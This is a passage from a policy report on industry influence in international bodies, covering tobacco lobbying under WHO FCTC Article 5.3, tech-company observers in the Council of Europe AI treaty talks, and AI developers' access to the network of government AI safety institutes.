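Declarations of interest were supposed to expose less obvious ties to the industry. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* sets out the forms it drafted for governments and observers for the 2018 conference. Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics* pointed out that the draft made the form voluntary for everyone except NGOs. Corporate Accountability maintains that governments decided to "require themselves" to file. Yet its leaflet urges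 governments to file and congratulates three regional groups of countries that did, which suggests that filing was not mandatory. Either way, a form about employment and funding would not identify an official whose ministry wants to sell more tobacco.

The guideline has probably done more to keep company employees off delegations than anything in Codex, where food companies' staff regularly sit on national delegations. Neither Reuters nor The Examination identified a serving tobacco-company employee on a delegation, though da Costa e Silva's letter suggests that she suspected there were some. The guideline has done much less to keep the industry's views out of delegations.

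### How far governments follow the guidelines at home

Delegates bring instructions from their capitals, so the rule depends on what governments do between conferences, and most do little. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) cites an extensive analysis by Fooks and colleagues of governments' reports, tobacco laws and guidance to officials. The analysis found that governments had put only 16 percent of the guidelines' recommendations into practice. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, which draws on the same analysis, reports that only 6 percent of parties had introduced more than half of them. Governments describe their own progress more favorably. In 2021, 73 percent reported having adopted or carried out "some measures" in the previous three years, but a single circular to health officials would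 count.

Interviews with officials help explain the gap. Male, Ralston and Nyamurungi (2022), in *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’*, studied Uganda, whose 2015 law includes key parts of the guidelines. Officials there widely regarded keeping the industry at a distance as the health ministry's job, even though other ministries also deal with tobacco companies. In Ethiopia, the state had owned the tobacco monopoly, and officials were accustomed to consulting it. In Bangladesh, conflicts of interest between officials and tobacco companies stalled the measures altogether. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, surveyed and interviewed people in 17 Indian states that had adopted policies under Article 5.3. They still judged implementation "far from desired".

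Ralston and his colleagues conclude that Article 5.3 has done much more to spread the idea that the tobacco industry's interests conflict with public health than to spread working procedures. They also find little evidence on whether the measures work at national level. Campaigners cite the article as a model for dealing with alcohol and fossil-fuel companies, and could also cite it for AI developers. Ralston and his colleagues warn that using it as a model can give the impression that tobacco control has already solved the problem.

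*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) is the widest survey of governments' conduct, covering 100 countries. The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control (GGTC) produces the index with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation. Civil-society groups in each country use public information to answer 20 questions, mostly about April 2023 to March 2025. The questions cover matters such as industry involvement in policymaking, unnecessary meetings and officials' conflicts of interest (GGTC, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, 2025). Lower scores mean less interference, and Brunei scored 14 while the Dominican Republic scored 98. Of the 90 countries that had taken part before, 46 did worse than last time, 34 did better and 10 stayed the same.

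The scores reflect policy changes as well as industry interference. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of the country's smokefree-generation laws among the main reasons. Such a repeal worsens a government's score whether companies lobbied for it or voters wanted it. The responsible minister, quoted by Metro News, called the index "ridiculous" and argued that smoking rates matter more.

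It is hard to use the index to test whether Article 5.3 works. The *Association* study compared 30 countries and found that those with more industry interference had weaker tobacco policies and more daily smoking among men. Part of that relationship is built into the index, because weak or delayed policies can raise a country's score. Governments that take smoking seriously may also be stricter about both tobacco companies and cigarettes, without one causing the other.

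Individual cases in the index are more informative than the ranking. In Slovenia, the anti-corruption commission released documents showing that members of parliament had copied lobbyists' written justifications into a bill to delay plain cigarette packaging by three years. Such clear evidence that lobbyists' text was adopted is rare in international bodies. In Malaysia, the deputy health minister admitted in parliament that tobacco and vaping companies had successfully lobbied to remove a ban on sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. A minister gains little from such an admission, so it is good evidence that the companies' influence was decisive.

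Finland is the best example of Article 5.3 changing a government's policy. The government had planned to give tobacco companies a central role in managing cigarette-butt waste. Civil-society groups complained to the parliamentary ombudsman, citing Article 5.3, and the government revised the plan. Municipalities now run the collection and public-awareness work, and the companies only pay for it.

### What Philip Morris claimed after Moscow

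The treaty's conferences offer fewer clear cases, but PMI's leaked papers allow a closer look at the 2014 conference. On its last day, Koddermann (2014) told colleagues that the company had achieved "nearly all of our objectives" and set out what had changed. Malaysia had proposed that governments "exclude tobacco from trade and investment agreements", which PMI had used to challenge anti-smoking laws. The final decision only reminded governments that they could take health into account when negotiating such agreements. The parties dropped the words "Prevention and Control of" from the title of a decision on e-cigarettes, and left governments free to regulate the products instead of banning them. PMI had also spent two years trying to prevent guidelines on testing cigarettes and reporting the results, and the parties postponed them.

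This email deserves more weight than David Hone's remarks about Shell and the Paris Agreement, because Koddermann was not speaking in public. But he was congratulating his own team, so he had reason to exaggerate. Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, the Thai delegate who chaired one of the conference's committees, told Reuters that delegates disagreed about e-cigarettes and that lobbying would not have determined the outcome. The parties also recommended a minimum tax of 70 percent on cigarettes. PMI opposed this recommendation, and Koddermann left it out of the closing email.

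The Vietnamese delegation is the closest thing to a link between PMI and the negotiations. It argued, as PMI did, that higher taxes would increase smuggling and that the treaty should not deal with trade disputes. A PMI executive then had what he called a "debrief lunch" with the delegates and reported that they favoured "moderate and reasonable measures". PMI's position appeared in both Vietnam's statements and the final trade decision. None of the published papers shows that Vietnam would have argued differently without PMI, or that other delegations gave way because of Vietnam. Vietnam has since banned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, PMI's main hopes for growth, so the company's contacts there did not secure its longer-term goals.

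Papers from Juul, an American e-cigarette maker, describe the method more openly. Peter Beckett, then a Juul executive, wrote of the 2018 conference that the big tobacco companies had friends among delegates from smaller developing countries, who "pass them documents and propose their wording for consideration". Juul hired Koddermann the next year, and his plan for the company included "drafting language" for friendly delegations and increasing the number of delegates from outside health ministries. Because the treaty excluded companies, working through government delegations was the obvious way to influence it.

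### The Philippine delegation

The Philippines openly followed this route at the conference in Panama in February 2024. It sent 30 people, the largest delegation of any government. The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025) used papers requested from a Philippine Senate committee to reconstruct how the delegates got their instructions.

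The parties were trying to set up a group of health experts to help write guidance on what cigarettes may contain and emit, a question they had left open for two decades. The Philippine health department at first supported the group. The agriculture department objected, and so did Mark Llandro Mendoza, an official responsible for the president's legislative agenda. Mendoza complained that the group would leave out "representatives from a tobacco growing country like the Philippines", and wrote that the delegation could not support "any measure" that would harm the tobacco sector.

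In Panama the delegation proposed what it called a compromise, under which the experts would answer to a small group of countries instead of the whole conference. The secretariat called this "highly unusual and unprecedented". According to the chair, support for the original plan was "overwhelming", but the Philippines, Jordan, Malawi, Zimbabwe, Guatemala and others prevented consensus for four days, and the parties postponed the decision. The delegation also opposed guidelines on tobacco advertising until the last minute, but with less success.

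The government had thus overridden its health ministry and helped to block a measure that tobacco companies disliked. There is no evidence that a company asked for this, and PMI declined to answer The Examination's questions. The government did have plenty of contact with PMI. The president received PMI's chief executive at the palace in 2022, and two months after the Panama conference the company opened a $150 million factory in the Philippines. But the country also grows tobacco and was expected to export more than 42 billion cigarettes in 2025, and the president comes from a tobacco-growing province. Its officials could have reached the same position on their own.

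Jordan raises similar questions. The head of its delegation, a trade-ministry official, read a statement opposing the expert group, although a campaigner said the health ministry had asked for the opposite. A former Jordanian trade minister was a PMI consultant until at least the end of 2023, while the government was preparing its position, and later became minister again. The trade ministry denied that the head of delegation had met tobacco representatives during the conference, and said it wanted a working group that every country could join.

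A 2010 Philippine circular limits officials' dealings with tobacco companies to what regulation requires, according to GGTC's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025). Yet the country's main tobacco law gives the industry a seat on the committee that regulates it. A company with a legal role in domestic policymaking has less need of an ally at the treaty conference, because it can try to shape the delegation's instructions beforehand.

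For the next conference, in Geneva in 2025, former ministers asked the president to put the health department in charge of the delegation. He chose the ambassador to the UN instead, with a health official as deputy. *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* (Cruz, 2025) lists the 23 members, but the list hardly supports the headline. About ten came from the health department or the food and drug regulator, and none came from a tobacco company. Unnamed sources called two agriculture officials industry-friendly. Both had held senior posts in the National Tobacco Administration, a government agency, and it is debatable whether such an agency is working to further the industry's interests in the guidelines' sense.

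### COP11 in Geneva

The 2025 conference brought together 160 parties and more than 1,600 registered participants. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that the parties agreed on several recommendations but not on new products or cigarette filters. Companies had the most to lose on those two subjects.

| Subject | Outcome in November 2025 |
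|---|---|
| Legal liability of tobacco companies | Passed, as a call for governments to consider stronger laws |
| Funding for tobacco control and tobacco taxes | Passed, as a recommendation |
| New measures such as bans on sales to younger generations | Passed, for governments to consider |
| Tobacco and e-cigarettes on UN premises | Passed, as a call for a complete ban |
| Plastic cigarette filters | No agreement on a ban |
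| Disclosure of what tobacco products contain | Informal consultations instead of a formal working group |
| E-cigarettes, heated tobacco and other new products | Postponed to the next conference, in 2027 |

The measures that passed did not require governments to do anything. On new products, Brazil proposed that governments take further steps to prevent nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small Caribbean state, proposed a text closer to the industry's argument that such products help smokers. The parties debated for many hours but could not reach consensus on either proposal.

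The claim that interference was "unprecedented" came from Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation that supports tobacco control and is an accredited observer. He pointed to the make-up of delegations, which he called "a bit out of control". The *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) reports that governments had also named interference as their main difficulty in carrying out the treaty. These people know the subject well, but no one has published papers from Geneva comparable to PMI's from Moscow.

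The best evidence of access comes from Honduras. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* found a Honduran government web page about a meeting with BAT, PMI and PMI's local subsidiary "with the aim of coordinating the country's position at COP 11". The government gave the private sector until 20 September to submit contributions. Inviting companies to help settle a negotiating position went against the guidelines, although publishing the meeting was consistent with them. The page does not show what the companies sent or what Honduras did with it.

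The World Vapers' Alliance, which has received tobacco money, urged Caribbean governments in August 2025 to defend vaping in Geneva. Saint Kitts and Nevis had already proposed a working group on the subject at the previous conference, so that campaign cannot have given it the idea, though earlier lobbying might have.

Tobacco groups gave Brazil at least as much attention. They lobbied the government commission that prepares the country's position, and a party of politicians and industry representatives travelled to Geneva, where they could not enter the conference but met the Brazilian ambassador several times. Even so, Brazil submitted the stricter of the two proposals on new products. The lobbyists may have softened it, but they did not get the position they wanted.

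Companies that sell these products gain from two more years without a decision, and a few objections were enough to cause that delay. The evidence shows that companies had access to some governments and that some delegations' positions resembled theirs, but not that the parties would have agreed if the companies had stayed away. Article 5.3 has therefore partly succeeded in keeping companies out of the meetings, but nobody has shown that it has kept their preferences from affecting the outcome.

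### Objections to exclusion

E-cigarette users have a case for being heard. People who have given up cigarettes for vaping have a direct interest in the conference's decisions, and their interest is not always the same as a manufacturer's. Supporters of *harm reduction*, the policy of moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products, argue that the parties ignore evidence for the policy because everyone present already opposes it. Knowledge-Action-Change, a British group, has called on the public to press the conference for more transparency.

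Most of the groups making this argument have ties to the industry. According to Tobacco Tactics, Knowledge-Action-Change has a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which PMI funds. The Consumer Choice Center, which has taken tobacco funding, set up the World Vapers' Alliance, which BAT has reportedly also funded. Another critic is Mark Oates of the campaign We Vape, whose consulting company received more than $300,000 from the Consumer Choice Center in 2023 and $522,000 in 2024. These ties are a good reason to refuse the groups observer status under the treaty's rules, but they do not show that the groups are wrong about vaping.

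Defenders of the rule have their own funders. Bloomberg Philanthropies helps pay for the index and The Examination, and has supported the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, the observer that first developed the index. The Bath researchers behind Tobacco Tactics are also observers. Unlike a tobacco company, a foundation does not lose sales when a government restricts cigarettes. But the foundation and these groups support one side of the argument, and much of what outsiders know about the conferences comes from them.

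A vapers' group with no tobacco money might still fail the test, since its aims must conform to those of the treaty. The secretariat's report on the 2025 applications makes it hard to judge whether such a group would fail. The Bureau recommended admitting three of the ten applicants and rejecting the other seven, including a Bolivian consumer-protection organisation. The report lists five possible grounds, from industry funding to having no tobacco-control activities, but does not link any of them to a particular applicant. The Bolivian group may have failed only because it works in one country. The parties could publish the ground for each refusal with very little effort, and doing so would answer the suspicion that they reject organisations for disagreeing with them.

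Tobacco farmers also complain of exclusion. An Indian farmers' federation called growers "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". Tobacco Tactics describes the main international growers' association as a front that cigarette manufacturers set up and run, and in 2014 the parties turned away the World Farmers Organization partly because they feared the industry would use it to get into the talks. Farmers do have other ways to be heard. The Philippine delegation argued for them at length in Panama, and governments can consult growers at home without giving a seat to the companies that buy their crop.

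Closing sessions to the public is more plausibly a real drawback. Oates asks why an international body that affects public health in nearly 200 countries should be able to "ban the media and the public". The secretariat answers that executives abused public badges. That is true, but it would justify stricter badge checks just as much as closing the gallery. Closure also leaves outsiders dependent on whoever remains inside. Reuters relied on notes taken by tobacco-control groups with observer status to learn what Vietnam had argued in Moscow. Public recordings would let critics and supporters check the same statements without lobbyists being admitted.

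A lawyer could also argue that Article 5.3 covers national policymaking but not negotiations between states, because it protects governments' own policies "in accordance with national law". Reuters reports that the industry's supporters already use the reference to national law to defend any lobbying of delegates that is legal in the delegates' own country. The guidelines support a broader reading, since they explicitly mention delegations to the conference, but they are only advice. Even if a court decided that the article covered only national policymaking, the parties could still refuse a tobacco company observer status under their rules of procedure, which require them to take Article 5.3 into account when they consider an application.

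## Internet companies as observers to the Council of Europe AI treaty

Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were non-voting observers when governments negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. The negotiations are the closest precedent for AI developers taking part in an international safety body. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries best known for its human-rights court, ran the talks from 2022 to 2024. It is separate from the European Union, which negotiated on behalf of its 27 members.

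The final treaty places weaker obligations on governments to regulate AI in private companies than in public bodies. This suited American trade groups that had lobbied against binding rules for business. But governments settled the wording in a drafting group that companies could not attend, so the companies' observer seats can explain only a little of the result.

### Who sat on the committee

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* summarises the committee's terms of reference, which gave each Council of Europe member state one vote. The EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States could take part without a vote. So could human-rights institutions, campaign groups, lawyers' associations, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the Council's "partner internet companies".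 Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay also joined the talks.

Formally, neither the United States nor Meta had a vote. Of the two, only the United States could sign the treaty, and this difference turned out to matter more than their equal voting status.

The companies got their seats through a partnership that the Council launched in 2016. The Council's list of participants for the committee's second meeting, in September 2022, includes 24 partners. Thirteen were companies: Apple, AT&T, BT, Cloudflare, Deutsche Telekom, Element AI, Google, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Orange and Telefónica. The rest were mostly trade associations and technical bodies.

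Most of the 24 partners, including Apple, Google and Intel, sent nobody. Meta sent five people, while IBM, Microsoft, Telefónica, a telecoms association and the engineers' organisation IEEE sent one each. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and ALLAI and the Istanbul Bar Association together sent 11 people, one more than all the partners combined, whereas at Codex industry heavily outnumbers civil society. The American delegation included no company staff, and its eight members all worked in the State, Justice or Defense departments. The list covers only one early meeting, so attendance may have changed later.

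By the end of the talks there were 68 non-state observers, according to *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by a Council official (Penninckx, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, so the precedent comes from an older generation of internet firms, some of which also develop AI models. Microsoft and the Council signed a cooperation agreement on AI in October 2026, long after the treaty was complete, according to *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026).

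### The closed drafting group

At its September 2022 meeting, the committee discussed the "zero draft", a first full text from its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. The United States proposed that a drafting group of potential parties to the treaty take over the writing, and Canada and the United Kingdom supported this, according to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The change removed companies and campaigners from the drafting but not the United States, Canada and Japan, which were potential parties even though they also had no vote.

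Accounts differ on whether the committee agreed to the drafting group. The official list of decisions, Council of Europe (2022), includes it. ICC, which had a representative at the meeting, writes that the committee did not formally approve the proposal and that the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar account from the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said the United States had put pressure on the Council's secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

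In January 2023 the committee upheld the decision. ICC reports that Slovenia and Austria had shown some sympathy for the observers, but that the United Kingdom and the EU suggested keeping the group closed and the other governments accepted this.

Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September session gives a milder account, in which some delegations preferred a smaller group and wanted to describe the draft publicly only after agreeing on its main elements. The Council's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records Schneider's defence that the Council had never opened every step of a treaty negotiation to everyone, and that observers had already contributed a great deal to the preparatory committee that met from 2019 to 2021.

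None of these reasons concerned corporate influence, so the exclusion of companies was a side effect. The parties to the tobacco treaty, by contrast, closed sessions to keep an industry out. Excluding companies still provided some safeguard, because a Meta employee could not sit beside a delegate while governments negotiated the wording.

Keeping companies out of the drafting group also meant keeping campaigners out. Six observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of International NGOs, asked to join the group or at least to watch it in silence. Four member states supported closer observation. The committee refused, but endorsed an alternative designed by Schneider. Under this plan, the committee would hold a full meeting before and after each drafting session and send observers the new text, with reasons for the changes, within a few days. Observers could then comment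 before and during the next full meeting.

This arrangement gave observers a text to respond to, but it failed on the most disputed question, whether the treaty should cover private companies. In September 2023 the ICC complained that the published draft left out the discussions on that point, so it could not comment on them in substance. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the final compromise came so late that observers had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Even she could not enter the drafting group.

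The change was sharp for civil society. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, says that campaigners had attended every meeting of the preparatory committee. The Council had also welcomed them when it updated its privacy convention. After the change, they could see what governments had agreed but not which government had objected to what, so they could not answer an objection while it still mattered.

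It is harder to say what campaigners would have won by staying in the room. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reproduces demands from 11 groups, including clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable AI systems and no blanket exemptions for defence or national security. The treaty has both exemptions. The zero draft had defined some practices that governments might prohibit, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but the final text leaves each government to assess whether it needs a ban. Governments could have made the same choices with campaigners present. Observers also got some of what they wanted. The network of national human-rights institutions, for example, welcomed the provisions on complaints and on human dignity.

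### What business observers asked for

After the September 2022 meeting, the ICC told its members that the zero draft covered private companies as well as public bodies, and that the ICC would monitor this closely (ICC, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A year later it sent the committee detailed comments with proposed wording for several articles (ICC, 2023).

The ICC proposed wording for use if the treaty covered companies, but did not ask governments to leave them out. Under that wording, each government would consider "a combination of mandatory and voluntary appropriate measures". The ICC also wanted a formal framework for managing human-rights impacts to apply only to high-risk systems, and responsibilities to take account of a company's size. It asked for a definition of AI consistent with those of other bodies, including the OECD, a group of mostly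 rich countries.

The treaty uses the OECD's definition. Penninckx explains that the drafters wanted to prevent many competing definitions, which was also the ICC's argument. This counts as taking up the ICC's position but not its wording, because the treaty copied the version that the OECD adopted in November 2023, which differs from the ICC's text. The United States and many European governments belong to the OECD, so they had little need for a business group to recommend a definition they had just agreed on.

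The private-sector clause resembles the ICC's proposal less closely. It lets governments take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the treaty's main obligations to companies. The phrase "appropriate measures" is so common in treaties that its presence in both texts is weak evidence of the ICC's influence.

Business observers also followed the work on HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Of everything discussed in the talks, it was the closest to a testing standard. ICC called it a key point for the industry representatives at the talks, who worried that it would conflict with the EU's AI Act. In January 2023 the committee decided to develop HUDERIA separately from the treaty and not to make it legally binding. This decision removed much of the risk for companies, but the chair had proposed it and governments had their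 own doubts about HUDERIA. Slovakia, for instance, thought that requiring the method for private uses of AI would be problematic.

### How the clause on private companies changed

Successive drafts moved from covering companies and public bodies together to letting each government decide how to deal with companies.

| Stage | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, September 2022 | Covered, along with the public sector |
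| First reading, completed June 2023 | Separate chapters for public authorities and for the provision of goods, facilities and services |
| Published draft, December 2023 | Option A covered both sectors equally; options B and C set a looser duty for companies |
| Version sent before the last meeting, March 2024 | New options allowed a government to opt out of covering companies |
| Final text, March 2024 | Each government applies the main obligations to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |

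Resistance to covering private companies began with the zero draft, when some delegations suggested in September 2022 that the treaty should focus on public authorities. The official report does not name them. The EU opposed this proposal once it had a mandate to negotiate. According to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU wanted the treaty to apply to systems developed or used by either public or private bodies.

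By January 2024 negotiators were arguing over whether the treaty should cover private companies by default. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that the United States and its allies wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a government opted in for its companies, while the European Commission offered an opt-out. Under the opt-out, a government would have to announce that it was excluding its companies. The meeting ended without agreement. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign.

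The committee approved the final text unanimously on 14 March 2024. Under Article 3, a government must apply the treaty to AI that its public authorities, or private companies acting on their behalf, develop or use. If a welfare ministry hires a company to sort benefit claims with an AI system, the treaty's obligations apply, including those on transparency, non-discrimination, remedies and risk assessment.

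If the same company sells a similar system to a bank, the government's duty is looser. The government must "address risks and impacts" from the private use in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can apply the same obligations as for the ministry, or choose "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir quotes the draft official commentary, which explains that a government needs legislative, administrative or other measures, and that acknowledging a risk is not enough. A government can amend its declaration at any time, and must report on its measures within two years of joining.

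A government that did nothing about private-sector AI would break the treaty. But the text does not specify how much a government must do, and a government could argue that voluntary guidance for companies was an appropriate measure. The treaty does not cover activities that protect national security, national defence, or most research and development.

In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, unanimously approved its opinion on the treaty. It welcomed the treaty but said that treating the private sector differently created "a significant loophole", according to the Assembly's own news service. Companies develop and deploy many of the systems that affect people's rights, and the Assembly argued that human-rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors.

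Ævarsdóttir, who wrote the Assembly's report, had preferred Option A. She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because full coverage would have remained the default. She considered the final "à la carte" system worse than either, but proposed no amendment because governments were unlikely to reopen a compromise they had struggled to reach. The Assembly instead asked every Council member to declare that it would apply the main obligations to companies in full.

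A month later, Patrick Penninckx told a workshop for digital companies that the treaty "applies to both public and private sectors". This is accurate but omits the choice the Assembly had objected to.

### Lobbying, American law and the wish for signatures

Companies lobbied through their trade groups. On 24 January 2024, while the committee was meeting, three American trade groups wrote to Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state (SIIA, 2024). They recommended against "binding standards for private industry", warned about giving authority over American firms to "an unelected European body", and complained that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American. According to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, they were replying to a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group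 that wanted the treaty to cover companies.

The letter cannot have created the American position. By June 2023, the press had already reported Washington's push to exclude companies, and the idea had come up in the committee nine months earlier. The trade groups may have made American officials less willing to compromise in the last weeks, though the officials then accepted a duty to address risks from private actors. Companies could also have influenced the position before September 2022. Rietig's work on the climate talks suggests that this would have been the best time to do so, but neither the committee's reports nor the ICC's notes mention contacts between companies and American officials in that period.

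The United States had its own reasons to resist. Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI without settling what private developers must do, as the trade groups pointed out. American negotiators would have been promising other countries rules that did not yet exist at home. In a letter to Blinken quoted by Ævarsdóttir, campaigners replied that the United States could take an exemption from any provision that conflicted with its law, without asking every other country "to sacrifice safeguards". Their legal argument is convincing, and it suggests that the dispute was also political, since an exemption for the United States alone would have drawn attention to how little it regulated its companies.

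Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States in wanting discretion. Ukraine, which has no AI company on the scale of Google or Meta, later chose "other appropriate measures." Some governments prefer discretion whether or not a company encourages it.

The 46 members held all the votes, so American preferences do not explain why Europe gave way. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but without their signatures the treaty's reach would have been much smaller, as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted during the final talks. The Council had wanted worldwide reach from the start. Even Ævarsdóttir accepted that a text for countries with different legal systems had to be flexible. The reported threat not to sign gave the non-members bargaining power that no company had.

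Most plausibly, the United States and its allies wanted a weaker duty for legal and political reasons, and the other governments accepted one to get their signatures. Companies also lobbied for a weaker duty, but the published papers are not enough to establish whether this changed anything. Governments closed the drafting group, which made corporate influence there harder to exert and to trace. Better evidence would be the instructions that American delegates received in 2022 and a list of the companies that officials met before writing them. Minutes of the drafting group would also help, because they would show which government proposed each version of the clause.

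### Signatures and legal force

The Council opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, so all five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out signed. Australia, Mexico, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and the Holy See also helped negotiate the treaty but had not signed it by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

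By then the treaty had 21 signatures but only one ratification, from the EU on 15 May 2026, so it was not yet in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force after a waiting period of just over three months. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

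Only three parties or signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies. Norway said it would apply the treaty's main obligations to them, as the Parliamentary Assembly had asked. The EU made the same commitment but will carry it out through its AI Act, so companies operating in Europe face few new demands from the treaty. Ukraine chose the looser option. The United States, where most of the large AI developers are based, had neither ratified the treaty nor declared how it would deal with private companies.

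## AI developers and the international network of AI safety institutes

In the Council of Europe's talks, companies had a defined status, with a list of partners and rules about which meetings they could attend. They have no such status in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), where government institutes that test AI models compare their methods. Developers attend its meetings as guests, but they own the models the institutes want to test, which probably gives them more influence than an observer's seat would.

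### Ten members and voluntary guidance

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI models. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency.

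Governments agreed to form the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

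The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is not a formal standards body, and nobody has to follow its advice. It also lacks the link to trade law that gave Codex standards their legal weight. Its main publication so far is *Best Practice*, a 20-page guide from July 2026 for *third-party evaluators*, which are outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

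The institutes' evaluation guide could still become influential. The institutes are likely to test models in the way they recommend to others. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires valid and reproducible evaluations, and an evaluator could use the guide to help meet that requirement. Formal standards bodies such as ISO, which can cite outside benchmarks, may also draw on the institutes' work.

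### The proposal for company observers

Before its first meeting, the Network had no written procedures for admitting members or making decisions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership. The proposal was outside advice, written for a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and not a government plan.

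| Proposed tier | Who could join | Vote | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established institute | Yes | Lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | No | Join working groups and observe decision-making |
| Observer member | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | No | Give expert advice in particular working groups |

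Adan and colleagues wanted companies' knowledge but worried about capture, so they suggested that the Network invite developers only to working groups that needed their expertise and where the risk of capture was lower. Developers might attend only some of a group's meetings, or contribute mainly through formal consultations, which would limit their influence or at least make it visible. A company might also have to keep the voluntary safety commitments that developers had made at the White House and in Seoul to qualify as an observer.

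The proposal is less firm about the Network's agenda. A working group on priorities "should not necessarily include companies", which discourages their presence without ruling it out. Clearly excluding them would be safer, because the choice of topics can decide so much.

Which working groups are suitable is also debatable. Adan and colleagues suggest that companies could help develop standard methods for testing models, since they have much of the expertise. But a testing method can determine whether a model passes, so a developer may care more about the method than about the Network's general priorities.

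The admission test would probably have kept out few of the largest developers. By late 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The proposal does not specify who would check whether companies followed them. At the San Francisco meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same weakness in companies' voluntary safety policies. "They just said they will," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

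The Network does not appear to have adopted the tiers or the protections. Its announcements in December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention ten members and a coordinator, but no associate members, observers or entry conditions for companies. The UK's role as coordinator resembles part of the small secretariat that Adan and colleagues recommended, but the British and American institutes were already organising the Network's work when the proposal came out, so the new role is weak evidence that anyone adopted the proposal.

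Companies have therefore gained access to the meetings without the public conditions that would have come with observer status.

### Developers in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul

The network's first meeting is the best documented. Leading AI developers joined government experts, academics and civil-society groups for two days of technical discussion, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024) reports that Amodei was the most prominent technology executive to speak and that staff from IBM, Apple and Salesforce also attended.

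Amodei, the Network's best-known company guest, told the meeting that governments should make safety testing mandatory but keep the requirements "flexible" because the technology was changing quickly. The Network has since issued only voluntary guidance, which is weaker than the mandatory testing he asked for.

Developers also contributed some money. Governments and philanthropies announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, following an agenda that the Network had drawn up. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners support, promised $1 million of this. None of the money was for running the Network, and the fund has independent administrators. The fund's share was less than a tenth of the total, so it is unlikely to have given developers much control.

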